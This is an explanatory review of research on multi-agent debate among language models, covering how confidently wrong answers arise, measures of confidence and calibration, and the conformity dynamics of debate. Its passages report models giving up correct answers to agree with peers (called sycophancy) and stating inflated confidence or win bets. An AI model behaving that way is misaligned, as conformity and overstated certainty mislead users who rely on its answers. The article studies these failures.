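# Diagnosing confidently wrong answers in multi-agent debate with log-probabilities and judge models

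## What is a confidently wrong answer, and how could a debate between models expose one?

In multi-agent debate, several large language models answer the same question, read one another's arguments, and revise or defend their answers before the debate produces a final answer. Researchers designed this procedure to raise accuracy, and in early tests it did. But a debate can also end with every model giving the same false answer in the same assured tone. The probabilities that the models assigned to each piece of text they wrote might help expose such an answer, as might the grades that a separate model gives to their reasoning. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, measured both on the same debates.

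Suppose two models are asked, "What is the capital of Tanzania?" The right answer is Dodoma. Model A answers Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city and former capital, with a stated confidence of 95%. Model B answers Dodoma, with a stated confidence of 90%. After each model receives the other's text, Model A repeats its answer and adds that Dar es Salaam has the main port, the biggest airport and most of the embassies. These facts are true but don't settle which city is the capital. Model B then writes that the point about the embassies is persuasive and changes its answer to Dar es Salaam, with a stated confidence of 95%. The debate stops because the models agree, and the user receives the wrong answer along with the accurate facts offered for it.

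A user who saw the two opening answers would at least have known that something was in dispute. The debate removed that clue and left a confidently wrong answer, which is an incorrect answer that scores high on a named measure of confidence. The definition requires naming the measure because there are several, and they often conflict.

### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of debate that many later ones resemble. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer the question independently. Each agent then receives the others' answers and a request to update its own, and this step repeats for a few rounds. With three agents running gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model of that time, and two rounds of debate, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on arithmetic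 expressions, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school word problems. A majority vote without debate scored 69.0% and 81.0%, respectively, so most of the gain on arithmetic came from the exchange of answers. On the word problems, debate beat the vote by four points, which is about the margin of error for a test of one hundred questions and therefore weak evidence that the exchange helped.

In some of these debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, because the copies found mistakes in one another's work. Debates typically ended in agreement, but sometimes the models agreed on a false answer, which they would then "confidently affirm".

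A debate needs a rule for turning the last round into a single answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares two families of rules. Under a consensus rule, the agents work toward a shared answer until more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agree. Under a voting rule, the agents choose among several answers at the end, for instance by casting one vote each or dividing up to 25 points among the candidates. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a third method, in which a new, neutral agent reads all the final answers and their reasoning, then writes its own answer. In the Tanzania debate, a voting or consensus rule can only return Dar es Salaam. A new agent might still answer Dodoma, even though both transcripts it reads give Dar es Salaam.

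Multi-agent debate has no settled definition, so Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) set their own in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies. They require at least two AI agents that work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single model that reviews its own work. Of the 151 debate designs in those studies, 38.4% include a judge that produces the final decision. In 81.5%, all the agents run on the same underlying model, which matters a good deal for whether any of them is likely to object.

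Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had earlier proposed debate for a different purpose, to help a person assess answers that are too hard to check unaided. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so if one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can win by pointing out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as a matter for experiment. An agent that gives in loses this game, whereas in the procedure of Du and colleagues the prompt only asks for an updated answer, and Model B has no penalty for giving in. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates helping a judge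 from improving answers and finds the later evidence mixed on both. Debate helped judges when the debaters could see a source article that the judge could not, but results were less consistent in other settings. It did not reliably produce better answers than one well-prompted model or repeated independent sampling.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and judge models

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then one is selected. Suppose that in the last round Model A has written "The capital is" and now gives the token "Dar" a probability of 0.90. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that number, ln 0.90 = −0.105, and raising *e* to the power of −0.105 gives 0.90 again. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.50 has −0.693, and 0.10 has −2.303,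 so lower values mean less confidence. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a string of tokens is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums. Three tokens at 0.90 each have a joint probability of 0.729, and their log-probabilities add up to −0.316. There are several ways to reduce a long answer to one such number.

The 0.90 is the probability of "Dar" as the next token given all the text before it, not a 90% chance that Dar es Salaam is the capital. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) showed how much the preceding text affects token probability by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Every round of a debate adds to the preceding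 text, so a change in token probability between rounds does not necessarily mean that the answer is better supported.

A judge model is a language model that grades other models' outputs or chooses between them. Its prompt usually contains the question, the text to grade and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. If a rubric awards one to three points each for following instructions, connecting reasons to the conclusion, and citing specific evidence, Model A's argument about ports and embassies might earn 3, 1 and 3, for a total of 7 out of 9. The low score for connecting reasons to the conclusion is useful because it reflects that true facts about embassies do not establish which city is the capital, though a more lenient judge model could easily give a 3. Because the judge works from the text alone, it can grade models whose makers do not release token probabilities.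 However, its grade reflects how good the argument looks, and a false answer can come with a good-looking argument.

### Two tests of a confidence score

One test is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, eight should be right. If only five are, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers summarize these gaps over many answers with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. If 45 of the 60 are right, accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 points. If 24 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 60% and there is no gap. The expected calibration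 error is then 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping to find errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that giving every answer the same score can achieve perfect calibration. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its scores don't indicate which answers to check.

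The other test, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a detector that treats low confidence as suspicious might be given three right answers with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones with 0.92 and 0.40. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The error at 0.40 ranks as more suspicious than all three right answers, but the error at 0.92 ranks as more suspicious than only the one at 0.95. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, giving an AUROC of 0.67, and the confident error accounts for both pairs in the wrong order. Halving all five confidence values would change the calibration substantially but leave the AUROC the same.

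### Three things called confidence

Papers on this subject use "confidence" for at least three quantities. Token probability is the one in the log-probabilities. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, like the 95% in the example. Consensus is the share of debating models that give the same answer. With some invented token probabilities, the answer "Dar es Salaam" from Model A might look like this:

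| Point in the debate | Token probability of "Dar" | Stated confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 0.55 | 95% | 1 of 2 models |
| Final answers | 0.90 | 95% | 2 of 2 models |

In the opening round, the answer is confident by one measure and close to a coin toss by the other two. Real models show gaps of this kind. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Accuracy ran from 16% to 29%. The models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on the same questions. On easier tests, the two kinds of confidence were about equally well calibrated or the sign of the difference varied, so the excess seems specific to questions that a model mostly can't answer. The models had at most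 about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that a model's stated confidence is not a readout of its token probabilities. The experimenters interfered with a model's internal state at the last token before the answer, which the model uses to compute the probabilities for the first answer token. If stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, the interference should have shifted it, but it did not. The internal signal that did affect stated confidence appeared only after the answer was complete. These results are consistent with the model separately assessing how well the answer suits the question, though that assessment may also be wrong.

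Copies of one model can also disagree while each reports, when asked, high confidence in its own answer. Du and colleagues found this with questions the model was unsure of.

High consensus does not guarantee a correct answer either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered the same graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often on the same questions and was slightly more accurate. These results measure one model's agreement with itself, but most of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted also use copies of one model. The copies' independent opening answers are repeated samples of the same kind, so early consensus among them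 deserves the same suspicion.

### The cell that a hesitation check misses

Given one measure of confidence and a threshold on it, every answer falls into one of four cells. The invented counts below cover 100 answers, 30 of them wrong.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** (above the threshold) | 58: accepted, no harm done | 9: accepted, and false |
| **Unsure** (below the threshold) | 12: checked needlessly | 21: checked, and caught |

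A common safeguard sends unsure answers to a person, a search engine or another model for checking. Here it would check 33 answers and find 21 of the 30 errors. A better checker wouldn't find the other nine, because the model gave those answers confidently and they are never sent for checking. Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the nine are just above the old one. If their token probabilities are 0.99, the threshold has to be higher than 0.99, and most of the correct answers would then be checked too.

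The problem predates chatbots. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls a model's high-confidence wrong predictions "unknown unknowns" and notes that methods that look for uncertainty cannot find them. Its method uses a limited budget to get the true labels of selected cases from an outside source.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often models are confidently wrong on questions they can answer correctly. They took trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, put them in a slightly different setting, such as the voice of a child with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways, two based on token probabilities and one on semantic entropy, which is the spread of meanings across repeated answers. For each measure they chose the threshold that misclassified the fewest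 answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as confident, and many right answers were classified as unsure. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and certainty measures. Both ranges cover only errors on questions where the model had the right answer available. They exclude errors that arise because a model has learned something false, which may well be even more confident.

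### What a second model can add

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that any uncertainty score computed inside one model will be low when that model is confident, even if the answer is wrong. It proposes running the finished answer through a second model and recording how improbable each token is to that model. Model A gave "Dar" a probability of 0.90, or −0.105 as a log-probability. If Model B gives the same token 0.08, or −2.526, the gap suggests that the answer may be wrong, which Model A's probabilities alone could not show.

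Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can help identify wrong answers even when a model is confident. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) isolates the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, as measured by a score that does not compare models. Among these answers, disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

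A debate could go further, since the second model gives reasons for its disagreement and the first has to respond to them. In the Tanzania example, the opening answers had already exposed the error, because Model B wrote "Dodoma" before it had read anything from Model A. Anyone who recorded those answers would have had reason to look up the capital.

A debate can expose a wrong answer only if the second model doesn't share the error, and models often share errors. If each benchmark question has three wrong options, two models that err at random would choose the same one a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds substantially more agreement than that, up to 97% for two closely related Llama models from Meta. More accurate models also agree more on their mistakes, so two strong debaters may disagree less often when they are wrong.

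*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, as one would expect with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, but the vote still often overruled a correct model. The benchmark did not let the models argue. For a debate to do better than the vote, the correct model would have to persuade the others before they changed its mind.

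## How can a debate make a false answer stick?

Treating other people's answers as evidence is usually sensible. Someone who gets 14 on a sum when four colleagues get 12 has probably made a slip. But if the four have made the same mistake, this habit misleads the one person who is correct. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) builds a small mathematical model of debate from this habit, in which a group can settle on a false answer even though no agent is biased towards it.

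### Beliefs as counts

Suppose five agents debate a question with two possible answers. Each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, an agent draws a pair of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer using that pair. Overall, the chance of each answer equals its share of the counts, so each agent answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. Choi and colleagues call this share the agent's belief. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and for each one adds 1 to the matching count.

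| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 3, 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 4, 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 6, 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 7, 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 8, 2 | 0.8 |

On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. This holds for any starting counts. If the belief is *p* and the counts add up to *S*, then *N* agents contribute *Np* right answers on average, and (*Sp* + *Np*)/(*S* + *N*) = *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

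A debate can lower belief in the right answer even if the model predicts no change on average. With probability 0.317, at most two of the five agents answer correctly in the first round, and this belief falls to 0.5 or lower. If only one agent answers correctly, the counts become 4 and 6 and the belief falls to 0.4. Its expected value then stays at 0.4, so later rounds aren't expected to raise it. The belief also becomes harder to change as the total count grows from 5 to 10 to 15. Five new answers make up half of the total after the first round but only a third after the second. Even if all five agents answered correctly in the second round, which has a probability of 0.01, the belief would only return to 0.6.

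Meanwhile, the agents agree more often without becoming more accurate. Two agents chosen at random give the same answer 52% of the time before the exchange and 54.4% after one round, a small increase.

Debate can make a wrong answer stick in a single case even when it has little effect on average accuracy. If the five agents vote on their opening answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they read one another's answers and revise their own before voting, the majority is right 66.7% of the time. The exchange turns a wrong majority into a right one in 14.1% of debates and a right majority into a wrong one in 15.6%.

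The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. Agents in a ring generally don't, because each reads only its neighbours, so they see different answers and their beliefs diverge. Agents built on different models may not either.

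A bigger simplification is that every answer adds one count, however good the argument for it, so an agent can't notice that a peer has multiplied wrongly. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term called private critique, which is extra weight that an agent assigns to the answers after considering the arguments. Suppose each agent in the example adds a total critique weight of 1 and gives 0.8 of it to the right answer. The expected belief becomes (3 + 0.8 + 3)/(5 + 1 + 5) = 0.618. If the agent gives the right answer only 0.4, the expected belief falls to 0.582. So debate moves agents towards the truth when their judgement of the arguments favours the right answer more than their existing belief does, and towards error when it favours the right answer less. Calibrated confidence could have a similar effect by giving more weight to the agents most likely to be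 right.

Even a helpful critique has less effect in later rounds, because the counts keep growing. The final vote also helps less as the agents' answers become more alike. In Liu and colleagues' bound on voting error, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent agents.

### Debate against a plain vote

If the martingale model is roughly right, a vote on the opening answers should do about as well as a debate followed by a vote. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

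| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The plain vote has the best average for both models, and longer debates do worse than shorter ones. However, much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with the two-round debate. On those six other benchmarks, Llama still scores about two points higher with the vote. Choi and colleagues also ran smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and with three copies of GPT-4, where the vote and the debate scored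 nearly the same.

They report that the individual agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds, as a martingale would. This description fits most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy was 54% in round one, although a single Qwen agent answering alone scored 81%. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on arithmetic, which a martingale model does not predict.

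These results are hard to reconcile with the early experiments of Du and colleagues, in which debate beat a vote by almost 13 points on arithmetic. Some of debate's apparent benefit may have come from better formatting, which makes it easier for a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. Using the extraction method from that earlier work, Choi and colleagues got 67.0% for Qwen's vote on word problems and 75.3% for debate. When they told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

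They also tried a version of debate, unusable in practice, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. This overstates what a real method could achieve because it also preserves lucky guesses, but it suggests that agents abandon many right answers in ordinary debates.

### Ten copies, three rounds

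A model that revises its answer after a debate has both read its peers' arguments and had a second try at the question. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in teams of ten copies of the same model. They used two sets of questions: GSM-Hard, which consists of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers substituted in, and what they call MMLU-Hard, which contains multiple-choice questions in college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

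Every agent answered alone in the first round. In the next two rounds, each debating agent saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers, starting with the most confident. The prompt warned that the peers might be wrong. In a second condition, called self-correction, agents revised their own answers without seeing any peers. In a third, they received reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether the extra text alone changes answers. In all three conditions the team's answer was the one that most agents gave. These are the accuracies after three rounds, in percent:

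| Questions and model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows and used two to three times as many tokens. Llama's differences could easily be due to chance. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard did not hold at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. At that temperature, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

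Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which debate fails. The first is conformity, where agents move to the majority's answer. They also call this sycophancy, the usual term for a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. They report rates of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. This seems to overstate how often agents gave in, because in their tables for the follow-up tests they count every agent whose answer matches the majority, including those that held it from the start. Comparing how much the copies agreed in each condition gives better evidence. On MMLU-Hard, agreement among Qwen copies was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction. For Llama, the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%. So reading peers' responses made the copies agree more without making the team more accurate.

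In the second failure, agents abandon correct answers. Ministral did this 70.0% of the time on GSM-Hard, while the other five rates ranged from 6.9% to 21.4%. The extra text itself, rather than conformity, seems to have caused Ministral's losses, since its copies agreed less after debate than after self-correction, and unrelated reasoning hurt it too.

Wrong agents also recovered, at rates between 8.0% and 18.9%. Comparing these with the loss rates can mislead, because loss rates are shares of the agents that started right and recovery rates are shares of those that started wrong. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral lost 14.8% of its right answers and corrected 17.7% of its wrong ones. If 60 of 100 agents begin with the right answer, about nine of them lose it and about seven of the other 40 find it, so fewer agents are right after the debate than before.

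In the third failure, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted. Among the Ministral teams on GSM-Hard, at least one agent ended with the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the team's answer was right on only 20.7%. Self-correction also produces this gap, and in five of the six rows the gap was wider than after debate. With ten attempts at a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck.

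The stronger evidence against debate is that it left some teams with no agent holding the right answer. On MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama copy had the right answer on 89.3% of questions after self-correction but on only 69.3% after debate. Once no agent holds the right answer, no method of counting votes can recover it. Debate also overturned majorities that were right. In 56 of the 100 cases where Ministral solved a GSM-Hard problem by self-correction but failed it by debate, most of the ten agents had been right in the first round.

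False answers stuck most clearly in a follow-up that tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard problems. Agreement within a team averaged 96.5% after three rounds, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for self-correction, so the teams had settled on wrong answers for about four in ten problems.

### What debate did to stated confidence

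The agents also gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows how overconfident individual agents were and the right–wrong gap, which is how much more confident the right agents were than the wrong ones. A larger gap makes confidence more useful for finding errors. All values are in percentage points, measured after the third round.

| Questions and model | Overconfidence: debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Right–wrong gap: debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
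|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 41.8 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 83.7 | 60.6 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 52.4 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 35.2 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 39.9 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 40.9 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Every condition produced extreme overconfidence. It was higher after debate than after self-correction in three rows and lower in the other three. Where it was higher, the main reason was that accuracy fell. For example, Ministral's average confidence on GSM-Hard was about 98% in both conditions, but its agents' accuracy was 14.4% after debate and 37.3% after self-correction.

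The right–wrong gap, however, was smaller after debate in all six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that debate makes stated confidence worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That holds when debate is compared with self-correction, but unrelated reasoning also shrank the gap in every row, and in four of them by at least as much as debate did. A longer prompt may therefore be enough to shrink the gap, even if the added text contains no persuasive wrong argument.

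Even before the agents had read anything from one another, their confidence scores were of little use for detecting errors because most were tied. Between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores were exactly 100, depending on the model.

### Mixed groups and stronger partners

Copies of a model tend to share its mistakes, so a natural remedy is to have different models debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. They ran all ten possible combinations on common-sense and general-knowledge questions and school word problems, and compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

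Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including those for all ten groups on the common-sense questions, and rose in the other nine. Many of these changes are too small to mean much, given standard errors of up to about four points. Of the 11 changes larger than four points, nine were falls, all in groups where GPT-4o-mini was absent or outnumbered.

Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can hurt even when stronger models are in the majority. For example, when two copies of Llama debated with one Mistral, accuracy dropped by 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points on the three tests, roughly twice as much as for three copies of Llama. But with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one weaker model, the largest drop was 2.2 points, which could be chance. A weak partner seems to do much less harm when the majority is good at the task. Mixing models doesn't always hurt, since the group with one of each gained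 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on word problems.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found similarly uneven results with mixed teams of ten. On GSM-Hard, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% after debate, far below the 58.8% for copies of Qwen. Yet Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, compared with only 39.3% for copies of Llama and 20.7% for copies of Ministral. On MMLU-Hard, the same pairing scored 48.0%, slightly above the 45.0% for copies of Llama but well below the 62.0% for copies of Ministral. These results are hard to interpret because each test used 100 problems and a single run, but anyone claiming that small models generally can't help each other has to explain the 62.0% on GSM-Hard.

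### When talking helps

The agents have a reason to agree in Du and colleagues' procedure and a reason to win in Irving and colleagues' game. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that both aims differ from finding the truth. If the agents aim only to win, in the worst case their messages carry no information about the answer, so reading them does not help a judge. If they aim to agree, they may discard the disagreement that would have revealed an error.

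Chen and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for a collaborative debate. Each debater looks for evidence the other has missed, accepts correct points, and lists ways its own claims might fail. Debaters must also support claims with quotations, which a program checks for an exact match. A judge model then reads the exchange and decides. If the two models' initial answers agree, they don't debate.

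The task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The performance measure was F2, a score out of 100 that combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flagged responses that did contain a mistake, and gives more weight to the first. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone averaged 77.3. With GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge, the pair scored 83.5 in collaborative debate, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing. When GPT-4o-mini debated collaboratively with the much weaker Mistral Small, it scored 79.4, lower than it did alone.

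The gain over the better single model was about two and a half points, for two different models of similar ability. F2 also penalizes false alarms only lightly. If half the responses contained mistakes, flagging every response would score 83.3. The comparison between the protocols is more informative than the small gain, particularly when the two models began with different answers. In those cases, consensus-seeking debate settled on one answer or the other largely regardless of which was correct.

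Chen and colleagues calculated that errors would fall by between 18% and 77%, depending on the pair and the task, if each pair settled on the right answer whenever either model had it. Models can correct each other in a debate when they make different mistakes, but they also need a way to establish which one is right, such as a quotation that a program can check.

### Do the findings carry over to stronger models?

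Most of the losses described so far come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A small change in accuracy can also hide many changes of answer in opposite directions. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted the two directions separately in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran three copies of a model through three rounds of debate on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam, and recorded whether the majority was right before and after. With GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy on 200 questions fell from 76.0% to 75.5% because six right majorities became wrong and five wrong ones became right.

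Across 6,525 debates among open models, debate corrected 804 wrong opening votes and overturned 251 right ones, a net gain of 8.5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that a vote among three agents with ten options is weak to begin with. The agents can give three different answers, and Li and colleagues' program then picks the one that comes first alphabetically. Some of the 804 corrections may therefore be ties that debate resolved correctly rather than wrong majorities that it overturned.

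Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision, in which each agent sees only its own earlier response, and counted ties separately. Debate scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher when ties counted as wrong, but the two were about level when a tie earned the score expected from picking at random among the tied answers. Debate among small models is therefore not reliably worse than private revision, although the experiments of Bertalanič and Fortuna might suggest it is, but this comparison gives it no clear advantage either.

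The risk of losing a right answer varied greatly between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5% of its right majorities, and six Qwen models lost between 5% and 48%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini each lost a single right majority in 200 debates. These samples are small, but the difference from the worst open models is too large to be due to chance. Sonnet revised its answers about as often as Llama did, so its lower rate wasn't simply due to stubbornness. It was better at choosing when to change its mind, which is what the private critique of Liu and colleagues is meant to represent.

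Longer reasoning also helps a model keep right answers, but it makes wrong ones harder to correct. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from low to medium, the share of right majorities it lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities it fixed fell from 16.0% to 12.2%. In a test of 100 questions by Bertalanič and Fortuna, ten copies of a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 86% on MMLU-Hard before debate and 90% after it, compared with 87% for self-correction. On GSM-Hard, the same model's score fell from 73% to 72% after debate.

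The most striking figures, such as Ministral's 70%, are therefore poor guides to what a debate among leading models would do. Even Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. But agents that have read the same arguments no longer give independent answers, however capable they are, so there is still reason to be suspicious when they agree after a debate.

Newer models may fail differently, by rarely changing their answers. In Qian's debates, which included three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, participants ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The questions asked for opinions and had no right answers, so this result may not hold for matters of fact. If it did, a correct model would rarely give up its answer in a debate, but a false answer that all the copies gave at the start would almost always remain at the end.

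## Do models grow surer as they argue?

When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked debaters for their confidence, most answered 100 before reading anything from a peer, so the scores had little room to rise. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead had each model bet on its own chance of winning the debate. Evenly matched debaters should start at about 50%.

### Two bets on the same debate

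Ten models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, argued for or against six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and wrote its opening before seeing any of the other side's case. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four setups, with these average bets, in percent:

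| Setup | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates where both sides bet above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Copies of one model, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

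Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated bets must average 50% over many debates, whatever the motions and whoever argues better. The final bets in debates between different models were therefore 33.3 points too high on average. This calculation doesn't require knowing who won, which is useful because Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably establish the winners. They tried a jury of AI judges, but the judges disagreed with one another and the same debate could get different verdicts. However, the calculation can't show which of the two debaters was overconfident.

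Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a chance of winning above 75%. This is true of their actual chances, but two bets above 75% in one debate don't prove an error, because the two sides had different information. Each had just written its latest speech and had not yet read its opponent's, so both could have had good reason to be optimistic. This difference in information can't explain overconfidence in the average bet over many debates.

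Telling models that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning brought the average opening bet to 50.0%, although individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. Their bets still rose by 5.8 points at the rebuttal, and then by a final 1.3 points that could be random variation. In another test, models were told to consider why their opponent might win, and their bets rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Much of the usual rise may therefore come from models not considering how they could lose.

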